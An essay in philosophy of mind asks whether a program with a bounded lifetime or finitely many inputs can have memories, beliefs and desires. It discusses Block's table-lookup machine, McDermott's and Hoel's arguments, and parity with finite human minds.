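# Can a program with a bounded lifetime or finitely many possible inputs have memories, beliefs and desires?

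## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers of mind and computer scientists both ask whether a machine can have memories, beliefs and desires. People already talk as if machines can. They say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, or that a booking system remembers last year's order. Some researchers have defended such talk. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that one may legitimately ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold, though he said he held this view partly to provoke.

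Suppose a program accepts only a few different inputs and runs for a limited time. Someone could then list every sequence of inputs it might receive, along with the output it would give for each. Some people conclude that it is a mistake to say the program remembers, believes or wants anything, since its outputs could be looked up in the list instead.

Another version of the objection is about time. If an operator will switch a program off in ten minutes and nothing inside it will survive, it can seem odd to say it has a memory, since there is hardly any "later" to keep things for. It can seem odder still to say it has a desire about next week. But a program can have a short life without having finitely many possible inputs, and the reverse is also true. A program could run for a century and still have a complete, though extremely long, list of possible inputs. One with ten minutes left might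 accept an endless variety of inputs, so no list of them would ever be complete.

### The bell program

A small program makes the doubt precise. At each step it receives one of three inputs: a bell, a question ("has the bell rung?") or nothing. It answers the question with yes if the bell has rung at any step since the start, and with no otherwise. It does not reply to a bell or to nothing. An operator starts the program, lets it run for 10 steps and cuts the power. The program does not count its steps.

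The program's *history* is the sequence of inputs it has received since it started. After four steps the history might be nothing, bell, nothing, question, and the correct answer is then yes. If the second input had been nothing instead of the bell, the correct answer would be no, although the latest input would still be the question. The program therefore can't answer correctly from its latest input alone. Many other programs can work without using past inputs. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, describes a vacuum cleaner that sucks if its square is dirty and moves to the other square if not, whatever came before.

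Textbooks differ slightly on what belongs in a history. *Agents and Environments*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, includes in the history both the inputs the agent has received and the commands it has issued. This makes no difference for the bell program, because its inputs determine its outputs.

A program, however, has access only to its present input and whatever earlier inputs have left inside it, not to its whole history. The *state* of a program is everything inside it at a given moment that affects what it will do next. If two runs of a program reach the same state, they will respond in the same way to the same later inputs, even if their histories differ. *Agents and Environments* calls the information that an agent carries over from earlier times its "memory or belief state", but describes this as a very general notion of belief. Even a counter that marks the program's place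 in a fixed list of instructions qualifies, so having a belief state in this sense does not settle whether a program believes anything in the way a person does.

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. Two rules describe it completely: one gives its next state, and the other its output, for each pair of present state and input. Shores (2009), in *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory*, summarises Marvin Minsky's classic presentation, in which time advances in separate moments (0, 1, 2 and so on) and nothing happens between them. Minsky also required that an output never depend on the input of the same moment, since no signal crosses a machine instantly. *Agents and Environments* permits a reply within the same step, provided the steps are long enough. The bell program follows this convention; otherwise a question at step 10 would go unanswered.

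The machine is *deterministic* if each current state and input has exactly one possible next state and output. The bell program is deterministic. A program that tossed a coin before answering would not be, and a list of its behaviour would have to give probabilities instead of single replies. *Resetting* a program returns it to its starting state, so that nothing from the earlier run affects the next. Since a history runs from the start, a reset also begins a new history. A computer might therefore run the bell program all year, resetting it after every tenth step, and no history would be longer than 10 inputs.

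Finally, two programs are *input-output equivalent* if they give the same outputs for every possible history, whatever happens inside them. One version of the bell program might make a mark when the bell rings and check for it when the question comes. Another might store every input in order and search the whole record. Both would give the same outputs. *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function, which pairs each sequence of inputs with an action, from the agent program, the concrete implementation that produces those actions. A table of stored replies would be another agent program for the same function.

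### Three kinds of finiteness

People may mean any of three things when they call a program finite, and they often shift from one meaning to another in arguments about memory and belief.

"Finitely many possible inputs" may mean that only finitely many different inputs can arrive at each step. The bell program has three. A device that registered temperature without rounding would have infinitely many.

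They may mean that the program has a *bounded lifetime*, a fixed upper limit on the number of steps it will run. This is a fact about the run, and one cannot determine it from the machine's states. *Computation and State Machines* (2016) applies the words "finite" and "infinite" to behaviours, meaning what a computing object does over time. It adds that people call a finite behaviour "termination" if they like the way it ends and "deadlock" if they don't.

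Or they may mean that the program has only finitely many internal states. Every program that works within a fixed amount of memory is finite in this sense. Har-Peled (2020), in *Algorithms & Models of Computation*, puts the number of states at roughly 2 to the power of the number of bits of memory. Even a thousand bits allow about 10^301 states.

A program with finitely many possible inputs and a bounded lifetime has finitely many possible histories. Neither condition is enough alone, because a program with an unlimited lifetime can always have a longer history, and one with infinitely many possible inputs has infinitely many possible histories after a single step.

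A program with finitely many states can still have infinitely many possible histories. For example, a lamp with one button that switches it between on and off has two states. If the lamp never wears out, someone could keep pressing the button for ever, and each additional press would make a longer history. *Agents and Environments* likewise assumes that time goes on for ever and defines a controller with finitely many states.

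If a deterministic program always begins in the same state, each history leads it to exactly one state. The number of states it can enter is therefore at most the number of its possible histories, plus one for the starting state. It may be far smaller, because many histories can lead to the same state.

Counting histories is simple. With P possible inputs at each step, there are P histories of one step, P × P of two steps, and so on up to the lifetime T:

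P + P^2 + ... + P^T

*Intelligent Agents* uses this sum to give the size of a complete table for an agent. For the bell program P is 3 and T is 10, so the sum is

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 + 2,187 + 6,561 + 19,683 + 59,049 = 88,572.

This count leaves out the empty history, before the first input arrives. A third of the histories, 29,524, end in a question and so need an answer. The right answer is no in the 1,023 cases where every earlier input was a question or nothing. In the other 28,501, the bell has rung at least once and the right answer is yes.

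So the list that the objection imagines could actually be written for this program. A clerk who wrote one line every ten seconds would finish it in about six working weeks. If the operator cuts the power after 20 steps instead of 10, the number of histories rises to 5,230,176,600, and the same clerk would need more than sixteen centuries without a break. This change in the operator's plan leaves the program's rules and states exactly as they were.

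### Three accounts of belief and desire

Whether the bell program believes that the bell has rung depends partly on what belief is. Philosophers disagree about that, though they roughly agree on what they are trying to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines a belief as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. We can have a belief without thinking about it at the time, such as the belief that we have heads. Desire differs from belief in its "direction of fit". According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, a belief has the function of matching how the world is, and a desire has the function of getting the world to match it. An *attribution* is a claim that a system has a particular belief or desire. Three accounts of what would make an attribution true give different tests for a program.

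On the *interpretation* account, a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict what it does. In the best-known version, Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting behaviour. One can predict a diver's path from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from what hearts are for. To predict that a woman will board up her windows and stock up on food, it is far easier to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict by the first two methods but fits a fairly simple pattern under the third. He accepts that a good enough chess machine would then have beliefs. McCarthy argued similarly that even someone who has the complete text of a program, and could work out its behaviour by simulation, may do better by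 ascribing beliefs and goals to it, for instance because the simulation is far too slow. He held that the ascribed beliefs should change sensibly as new information comes in, make the machine's behaviour somewhat rational, and be no more numerous than its behaviour and internal changes require. A stone has no beliefs under these conditions, because it does nothing that would require them. McCarthy assigned beliefs to a machine according to its internal state, so his version does not depend on outward behaviour alone.

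The *functional role* account identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a hard drive, which can be made of plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it has the right causal relations to a computer. Beliefs, too, have typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light causes the belief that the shirt is red. A belief that some action would bring about a result, together with a desire for the result and no stronger contrary desire, causes an intention to act. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, stresses that this describes desire by its role in producing action and not by any particular feeling. A simpler, related account identifies an attitude by its effects alone. It treats the attitude as a *disposition*, a property that consists in what a thing would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions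 ever arise. Salt in a dry jar, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory of desire is of this kind. On that theory, if Nora desires tea, that is because she is disposed to get herself some, and any warm feelings about tea are a side effect.

On the *representation* account, the system must contain something that carries content, as a sentence or a map does. Behaving in the right way is not enough. Jerry Fodor took these internal items to be sentences in a "language of thought". A robot that believes that water is H2O would store a sentence saying so, which it could use when someone asks about water or when a plan depends on it. For Fred Dretske, an internal state represents a fact if some part of the system has the function of entering that state only when the fact obtains. Certain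 marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water poor in oxygen, and Dretske could say that the magnets indicate the direction of safety. He did not count this as full belief, which he thought requires many such indicators that work together to guide behaviour and are shaped partly by learning. He regarded the question of how many are needed, and how closely linked they must be, as one about where to stop applying the word "belief". The account also covers desires if the internal item represents a goal. *Agents and Environments* describes an agent that stores the goals it still has to achieve along with its other information, and removes each goal once it has achieved it.

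Philosophers can hold more than one of these views. Fodor thought that beliefs are internal representations and that a representation counts as a belief because of the role it plays. Dennett combined functional roles with interpretation. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have raised a problem for combining roles with representations. If what a state represents depends on its function, and its function depends on how evolution or learning produced it, then its present causes and effects do not determine what it represents. Two systems could have internal states with exactly the same causal role but different functions, because the systems came about in different ways.

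## The argument that a finite program could be replaced by a table

People usually put the objection to memory, belief and desire in finite programs in a sentence or two, and it sounds stronger that way. It relies on the idea of a *table machine*, a device that only looks up replies stored in advance, one for each possible history. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The program has finitely many possible histories.
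2. So some table machine is input-output equivalent to it.
3. That table machine has no memory, belief or desire.
4. If one of two input-output equivalent systems has no memory, belief or desire, then neither does the other.
5. So the program has no memory, belief or desire.

Step 2 follows from step 1. For the bell program, the table machine would hold the complete list of histories with their answers.

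Many people make the judgement about the table machine in step 3 at once. The machine finds the right line and prints what is on it, without working out whether the bell has rung. The judgement is least secure for memory, because the machine has to keep track of the history so far to find the line. Step 4 then applies the same judgement to the program. This step is easy to leave unstated, but it needs the most support.

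### Block's machine

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) traces the table idea to a passing remark by John McCarthy in 1956, more than twenty years before he wrote about the beliefs of thermostats. McDermott quotes McCarthy and Claude Shannon, who edited the volume *Automata Studies* that year, as holding that a definition of thinking must include "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

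The philosopher Ned Block worked the idea out in full in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against a definition of intelligence that grew out of Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which (*The Turing Test*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Block removed the interrogator's judgement from the definition because people are easy to fool. He thought the best version defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, and he spoke of a capacity so that the definition would still cover people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

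He starts with *typable strings*, which are series of sentences that a typist could type one after another in an hour. There are finitely many of them, because only finitely many strings of English letters are short enough to type in that time. Some are *sensible strings*, which read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. If the interrogator goes first and each party types one sentence per turn, a string is sensible when every even-numbered sentence, which is the machine's, is a reasonable thing to say at that point. The standard is loose enough that a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the interrogator opens by asking for nonsense.

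A large team of programmers writes out all the sensible strings and records them on tape. To keep the replies in character, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew asked her to answer silly questions by teletype. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds every string that begins with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, picks one at random and types its fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up. The list must be complete, because the machine would have no reply if the interrogator said something the programmers had overlooked.

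Block also describes a version that uses less tape. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on. The result is a tree that branches only where the interrogator has a choice, and the machine follows one path down it. This version is deterministic, so it is a table machine in the strict sense.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man will play brilliantly, but his play will give no evidence of his own ability. In a footnote, Block adds that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its intelligence is borrowed. A machine of the same kind that came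 together by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a thing. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them also make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. The number of strings is then

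(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. He added that the machine might not even break the laws of physics, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and the tapes can be as small as one likes.

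This example is a good reply to a definition. Philosophers call it "Blockhead", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they often present it as a knockdown objection to the Turing test. The example is less useful in arguments about real programs. A clerk could write out the table for the bell program, but no one could store a table for an hour of open conversation, so a real device that converses for that long must be doing something other than looking up whole histories.

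Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. This denies step 4 as it applies to intelligence. Block did accept something close to step 3, since he wrote in another footnote that his machine has no mental states, but he drew no conclusion about other machines that give the same replies. He thought that people might one day make an intelligent machine by building in general ways of learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would be its own.

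Block's argument relies on the premise that a finite system can have a mind. To extend his example from typed conversation to a whole robot, he needed an intelligent being to have only finitely many possible sequences of sensory input in a given time. He asks the reader to imagine Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the pictures have a fixed size and the series a fixed length, there are finitely many possible series. He says that if the Martians were otherwise strikingly like us, no one ought to deny them intelligence because of their eyes. Anyone who cites Block to show that a being with finitely many possible sequences of input has no mind is therefore rejecting one of his premises.

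### Turning an intelligent program into a table

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, believed that almost everyone had accepted Block's verdict on the machine without thinking much about it. He set three conditions for a fair version of the thought experiment.

The table has to be exhaustive, without programming tricks that shrink it. Suppose the interrogator types "My name is Pradeep" and warns that a question about it will follow. Storing the name in one place would let the same branch serve for Fred and Michio, but ordinary programs work that way, and with enough such savings the result is no longer a table. McDermott's estimate of the full size is far larger than Block's. He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and arrives at about 10^367 possible inputs per turn. Over 50 exchanges that makes 10^18,350, although he gives the figure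 as 10^17,500. Either way, one tree would need far more parts than the observable universe could hold.

McDermott also requires that the table not be made by thinking beings acting out every conversation, which is how Block pictured it being made. If an actor at the other end of the line answered as Aunt Bertha, that would be cheating, because the interrogator would be talking to the actor. If instead a crowd of actors, one for each thing the interrogator might type next, recorded their replies a moment beforehand, the interrogator would receive the recording that fit. He would still be talking to an actor, with a slight delay. The actors could work two turns ahead, or three, until they had recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point along the way at which the interrogator stops talking to actors, so he disqualifies a table made like this as a recording of other people's thoughts.

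His remaining condition is that a program might turn out to be a correct model of a human mind, at least leaving conscious experience aside. If this were impossible, no program that passed the test would be intelligent, and nobody would need to imagine a table to prove it.

McDermott then describes a way to produce the table without actors. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha. It reads what the interrogator types, works out a reply using its store of knowledge, updates the store and begins again. Since it has only an hour, it can repeat this loop only a limited number of times, so an automatic procedure can rewrite it. The procedure makes a separate copy of the program for each thing the interrogator might type first. Within each copy the input is fixed, so the procedure can carry out the program's reasoning in advance and replace it with the finished reply. It repeats this for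 each later input until every branch reaches the end of the hour. The result is a table, an immense list of conditions and replies.

The version of the bell program that makes a mark when the bell rings is a simple example. The procedure makes three copies of the program, one for a bell at step 1, one for a question and one for no input. In the bell copy, the mark is certain to be there at step 2, so the procedure writes "yes" as the answer to a question at that step. In the other two copies it writes "no". After ten rounds it has written every answer, and no instruction to make or check for a mark remains.

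McDermott asks at what point in a series like this an intelligent program stops being intelligent. Its replies never change, and he finds no plausible point. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table has them too. He thinks even particular beliefs survive. The model may have stored a sentence recording that her husband's name is Herb. The table contains no such sentence, but "Herb" appears as the reply in an enormous number of places, and McDermott takes the belief to consist in all these dispositions to reply.

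McDermott in effect reverses the argument against finite programs. If equivalence can show that a program lacks beliefs because a table machine lacks them, it can equally show that a table machine has beliefs because a program has them. But his version also has a weakness. His procedure preserves what the program types and when it types it, but it is disputed whether it also preserves what the program believes. A series of small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Someone who sides with Block could say that the important change occurs when the procedure discards the store of knowledge after using it to write out the replies. On this view, the reasoning took place during the rewriting, so the finished table does not reason.

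He also makes a point that does not depend on beliefs surviving the rewriting. For any program that runs for an hour on finitely many possible inputs, one can draw a tree of the states it might pass through. Such a tree would be a correct diagram of a table machine, but also of a detailed model of Aunt Bertha, because a program that keeps taking in new facts as it talks will almost certainly never be in the same state twice. The tree doesn't show how the program gets from one state to the next, so the fact that its possible runs form a finite tree is no evidence that it looks anything up.

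### A dilemma about behaviour and processing

A defender of step 4 has to explain why equivalent systems would be alike in memory, belief and desire, since they can differ in many other ways, such as their size, speed and number of states. The two versions of the bell program also differ in what they keep. An engineer who opened the version that stores every input could find out at which step the bell first rang, but if she opened the version that only makes a mark, she could find out only that it had rung.

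Step 4 might be true because these states depend only on what a system does, and would do, in every possible history. But then it doesn't matter that the table machine works by looking things up. If the bell program's behaviour is enough for it to believe that the bell has rung, then the table machine believes so too, and step 3 is false. A critic might say that the behaviour is not enough, but would have to show that by examining the behaviour. The table would not help, since both machines behave alike.

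Suppose instead that the states depend at least partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Step 3 may then be true, because looking up a stored line may be the wrong kind of process. But the bell program makes a mark and checks for it, rather than looking up stored lines. Step 4 therefore fails, because the objection to lookup doesn't apply to this program.

There are reasons, unrelated to tables, to think that behaviour alone does not settle what someone believes or wants. Block credits one to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A man who wants an ice cream will take one that you offer him only if he knows what it is and has no stronger wish, such as to avoid owing you a favour. How he acts on the desire depends on his other beliefs and desires, so different combinations of attitudes could lead to the same behaviour. Block thought that this and similar objections refuted behavioural definitions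 of belief and desire. He invented his machine because he thought they did not work against a behavioural definition of intelligence.

One can accept both step 3 and step 4. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argued that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. He thought the example even supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he wrote that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. If the same is true of belief, then the table machine has no beliefs because of how it talks, and any equivalent program has none for the same reason.

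This is consistent, but it does not help someone who argues from finiteness. The critic would have to find a fault in how a particular program behaves, and would then no longer need the table. The fault would also be hard to identify. Block considered the objection that a machine with last year's tapes could not discuss this year's news. He answered that an intelligent person might also know nothing about current events, and that the programmers could choose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had been out of touch for twenty-five years.

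Daniel Dennett suggested a compromise in response to an early version of Block's paper. He would count sensible replies as a sign of intelligence only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A table machine might fail this condition, in which case step 3 would stand, even though the test still relies mainly on behaviour. But an equivalent program might meet it, and then step 4 would be false. Block pointed out that Dennett had already conceded the main issue, since the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

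A critic could also claim that belief and desire require some kind of processing that no program with finitely many histories can have. This argument wouldn't rely on the program being equivalent to a table, but it is hard to say what the processing would be. The bell program follows the same rules whether the operator cuts the power after 10 steps or leaves it on forever, and a complete table exists only in the first case. So whatever the critic thinks is missing in the first case can't be anything in the program's rules.

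### Hoel's argument about consciousness

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses equivalent systems to examine whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are conscious, meaning that they have experiences. He argues that no testable theory of consciousness could tell apart two systems with the same behaviour. His argument does not assume step 4, because he does not claim that two such systems must be alike in consciousness.

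In Hoel's framework, researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing a prediction, derived from the theory and data about a system's inner workings, with an inference from what the system reports or does. In a psychology laboratory, the prediction might come from a brain scan and the inference from the button a volunteer presses. If predictions and inferences always disagree, the theory is false.

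The researchers then swap the system for another that has the same inputs and outputs but works differently inside. Their inferences stay the same because the behaviour does. If the theory's predictions change, they no longer match the inferences, and the swap refutes the theory before anyone runs an experiment. If the predictions stay the same whichever system they swap in, the predictions must depend on behaviour alone, as the inferences do. The two could then never disagree, so no experiment could count against the theory. Hoel calls such a theory trivial. He and Johannes Kleiner had described this dilemma in earlier work, which generalised an argument by Doerig and colleagues about rebuilding neural networks with loops as networks without them.

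Hoel applies this to a language model through a chain of swaps. Once a basic model has been trained and put into use, its function from text to text is fixed. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a much simpler network, with only one layer between input and output, can approximate that function as closely as one likes. A lookup table can then list the simpler network's output for every input. Hoel argues that a theory on which the table is conscious would be trivial, because it could rely only on the table's inputs and outputs. If a theory on which the language model is conscious relies on something that disappears along the chain, such as the model's many layers, the swaps refute it. Otherwise it relies on the inputs and outputs, which stay the same throughout, and it is trivial too.

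Hoel says that the argument makes few assumptions, but they are substantial. It assumes that a theory of consciousness must be testable and informative, and that some theory of that kind is true. It also assumes that widespread mismatch after a swap is enough to refute a theory, and that the evidence that a language model is conscious comes only from its inputs and outputs. Hoel accepts that if no informative theory is true, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that no such theory is available on which language models are conscious.

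Hoel makes an exception for systems that go on learning while they run. He calls a system *static* if it always gives the same output for the same input, apart from differences due to chance or to internal changes that its inputs did not cause. A static table can't replace a learner, because the learner's answer to the same question may change with what has happened to it. Hoel does not accept a table that receives the whole history with each new input as a proper substitute, because its inputs would differ in kind from the learner's. He says chatbots receive their history in this way, with the whole conversation so far going back into the model at every turn. He proposes continual learning as a necessary but not sufficient condition for consciousness, and he leaves open whether a model might be conscious during its training.

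The exception is doubtful for programs with a bounded lifetime and finitely many possible inputs. A table machine can receive one input at a time, as the program does, and keep its own record of the history. It is then not static by Hoel's definition, because it answers no to a question before the bell and yes to the same question afterwards. Hoel says that a substitute for a learner could itself learn, for instance through changes to its internal memory. If keeping a record counts as learning, a program that learns can have an equivalent table machine that also learns, and theories based on learning face the same two-sided problem as the others. Hoel does not claim to have ruled out every substitute for a learner. He asks whether one could cover every possible history without relying on infinities, and for a program with finitely many histories, it could. He also sketches a stricter idea,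 "mortal learning", which would exclude any system that reads from and writes to a separate memory. That would disqualify the bell program's mark as well as the table machine's record.

Hoel answers two objections to earlier versions of the argument. The first is that after a swap, a functionalist theory's predictions would change along with the inferences, so the two could never conflict. Hoel responds that such a theory is trivial. The second is that theories should be tested only on humans, ignoring what any substitute reports. Hoel grants that this is conceivable but thinks it shields theories artificially. He adds that anyone who adopts this restriction has no grounds for thinking that language models are conscious, since nothing a model said would count as evidence.

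The proposal to set substitutes aside is stronger than Hoel allows. Suppose a theory implies that language models are conscious and lookup tables are not. Hoel says that swapping a model for a table refutes the theory, because the table behaves as if it were conscious and the theory implies that it isn't. Yet he also holds that the table isn't conscious. If he is right, the theory was correct about the table, and the researchers who judged it by its behaviour were mistaken. He could reply that if behaviour misleads us about tables, it may also mislead us about language models. That would be a good reason to doubt that they are conscious, but it wouldn't prove that they aren't.

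The argument would be difficult to extend to belief and desire. Hoel accepts only reports and other behaviour as evidence of consciousness, and leaves a system's inner workings to the theory under test. On the functional role and representation accounts, inner workings are part of the evidence for a belief. An engineer can find the bell program's mark, erase it after the bell has rung and see whether the next answer changes from yes to no. In the table machine she would find a different arrangement. A theory of belief could distinguish the two without any mismatch with the evidence, because the evidence would include more than outputs.

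The charge of triviality is also much weaker against an account of what belief or desire is. On the theory that desires are dispositions to act, and on some versions of the interpretation account, what a system wants or believes depends only on its behaviour, so Hoel would have to call these theories trivial. That is a serious complaint about a theory of experience, if experience is something over and above behaviour. But the usual account of solubility is open to the same complaint, since no experiment could find a soluble substance that wasn't disposed to dissolve, and no one rejects it for that reason.

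## Human beings also have finite lives and finite inputs

None of the argument's five steps depends on the system being a program. Suppose a person lives for a limited time and her senses can deliver only finitely many inputs. Then she has finitely many possible histories, and some table machine is input-output equivalent to her. If that machine has no memories, beliefs or desires, and equivalent systems must be alike in these respects, she has none either. But people do remember, believe and want things. So if people are finite in this way, the argument contains a mistake.

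This is the *parity argument*. It shows only that having finitely many possible histories doesn't prevent the bell program from believing that the bell has rung, not that the program does believe this. Similar reasoning applies to a short remaining lifetime. A woman with ten minutes to live still remembers where she grew up, so a program can't lack memory merely because an operator will switch it off in ten minutes.

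A critic could avoid this objection by denying that people have beliefs. Paul Churchland and a few other philosophers do deny it, but they do so because they expect neuroscience to replace the idea of belief with a better one. Their reason doesn't depend on how many inputs a person might receive.

A simple program can have a great many possible histories if it runs for long enough. At one step per second for a century, the bell program would have about 10 to the power of 1.5 billion, though it would still only make a mark and check for it. Block estimated only 10^1500 for an hour of conversation. So a critic would also have trouble arguing that the number of possible histories matters because a person has so many more than the bell program.

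### Rounding off the senses

People have limited lives, but it is less obvious that they have finitely many possible inputs, because light and sound seem to vary smoothly. Block imagined a surface that covers all of someone's sense organs and rounds off whatever reaches them. A stimulus of 0.111... units might become 0.11 units. He claimed that if the rounding were fine enough, it would make no difference to the person's mind or behaviour. The rounded values could then count as the person's inputs, and there would be finitely many sequences of them in a finite time.

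Block thought that sensory physiology supported this claim, though he did not give the evidence. He had also heard of a more general argument from physics, that a system that responded to every difference in its input, however small, would have to be an infinitely powerful amplifier, and no physical system is one. He admitted that he didn't know enough physics to take the argument further.

The parity argument holds even if the rounding affects what a person does. A brain may magnify tiny differences, so rounding the light that reaches someone's eyes in the morning might lead her to a different decision in the evening. She would still have memories and desires while she wore the surface. Block's Martians, whose eyes send the brain a series of black and white dot pictures, support the same point without any claim about human physiology. Even with only 100 dots per picture and 24 pictures a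 second, there would be roughly 10 to the power of 2.6 million possible hour-long series. That number is finite, but it is hard to see why that should count against a Martian's having beliefs.

### People as finite automata

Some philosophers have gone further and treated the whole person as a finite automaton. Arthur Burks, a philosopher and computer scientist, did so in his 1973 paper *Logic, Computers, and Men*. Laing (1990), in *Machines and Behavior*, states Burks's thesis as the claim that for each human being there is a deterministic finite automaton with equivalent behaviour. The thesis covers only people's behaviour, not what happens inside them, but the argument against finite programs also starts from equivalent behaviour.

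Burks's paper convinced the philosopher R. J. Nelson that "all natural human functions" are finite automata, or can usefully be modelled that way, as he wrote in *Machine Models for Cognitive Science*. According to David Israel's 1985 review of Nelson's 1982 book *The Logic of Mind*, Nelson refused to identify the human mind with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, because human memory is obviously finite. He also rejected the suggestion that a person together with her surroundings, such as the paper she writes on, is such a machine. In a finite life, she could fill only a finite number of notebooks.

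Nelson gave detailed accounts of beliefs and desires in terms of automata, rather than concluding that people lack them, and left only raw feelings such as pain outside his theory. In *The Concept of Superautomaton*, a reply to Israel, he explained that part of his model needed the powers of a Turing machine in principle. Real brains and digital computers are finite machines that only approximate one, but he thought this limit had little theoretical importance. Unlike Burks, he took human beings to be non-deterministic automata. This affects the parity argument only in that a list of someone's behaviour would have to give probabilities.

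The idea that brains are finite machines is older than Burks's paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a theory of the brain as a network of simple on-off nerve cells. Piccinini (2004) points out that McCulloch and Pitts knew their networks were less powerful than Turing machines.

Steinhart (2003) argues in *Supermachines and Superminds* that every organism is a finite automaton. A cell contains only finitely many atoms, and at any moment it takes in and gives out only finitely many molecules. Molecules fit together like keys and locks. A key can sit in a lock in infinitely many positions, but when someone turns it, the lock either opens or doesn't. Steinhart concludes that each cell has finitely many states, and so does any finite network of cells. The argument depends heavily on the comparison with locks. If some reactions in a cell varied smoothly with the exact positions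 of its molecules, counting its atoms would not show that it had finitely many states.

### A limit from physics

Physics offers a limit that doesn't depend on how cells work. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of space with a finite size and a finite amount of energy can hold only a finite amount of information. By information he meant something that one can store and reproduce, as he told Plus, a mathematics magazine. If the region has radius R and contains energy E, the *Bekenstein bound* on the number of bits I is

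I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.

An archived version of Wikipedia's article *Bekenstein bound* applies the bound to an average human brain. It assumes a mass of 1.5 kilograms and treats the brain as a sphere of 1,260 cubic centimetres, with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. The result is a limit of about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, which allows at most about 10^(7.8 × 10^41) different states.

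This is an upper limit on the information needed to describe a brain down to the quantum level. It counts all the energy equivalent to the brain's mass, so it is a poor guide to how much anyone could remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports estimates of between 10^13 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and describes a method that allows a few bits for each. Even the highest resulting estimate of memory capacity would be more than 10^26 times below the physical limit. That estimate may still be too high, because the brain is highly redundant and some synapses may not contribute to memory.

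A limit on states also limits the inputs that matter. An input affects a deterministic machine with N states by taking it from each present state to a next one, and there are at most N^N ways to do that. If two stimuli would have the same effect from every state, they are the same input as far as the machine is concerned. So even if light varies smoothly, it can affect a machine with finitely many states in only finitely many ways at each step. (This counts any outward reply as part of the next state.)

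In *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that our minds are finite, as computers are, and that we needn't worry about it. A computer has only finitely many states, though its variety may seem endless.

### A test that lasts five hundred years

One objection to Block's table machine is that its programmers have to know how long the test will last, so the machine could fail a test that ended at a random time. Block replied that people depend on a time limit too. Even with twelve hours between question and answer for eating and sleeping, few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. Human beings would therefore not meet a definition of intelligence as the ability to pass a test of any length.

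Medicine might one day remove the upper limit on human life. Block answered that people would still die in accidents, because the chance of avoiding them for ever is zero. In one of his examples, the molecules in the two halves of someone's body all happen to move in opposite directions and tear her in half. The programmers could prepare enough tape for the median human lifespan, so the median machine would last as long as the median person.

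If people died only in accidents, no individual would have a fixed limit on how long they could keep talking, but each table machine still would. Block replied that how long people can keep talking also depends on their memories. He said nobody knew whether people have a mechanism for "erasing" what is in long-term memory. If they don't, their memories would eventually fill up and they would no longer be able to hold a normal conversation. Beings who went senile within two hundred years for this reason could still be intelligent beforehand.

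Even if people can erase memories, their memory capacity is finite, and Block thought a modified machine might use this limit to keep conversing forever. If human memory can hold no more than two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could perhaps write circular conversations that return to their beginnings after a thousand years. A being with a far better memory would find the machine's conversation intolerably repetitive, but Block thought such a being would find human conversation just as repetitive.

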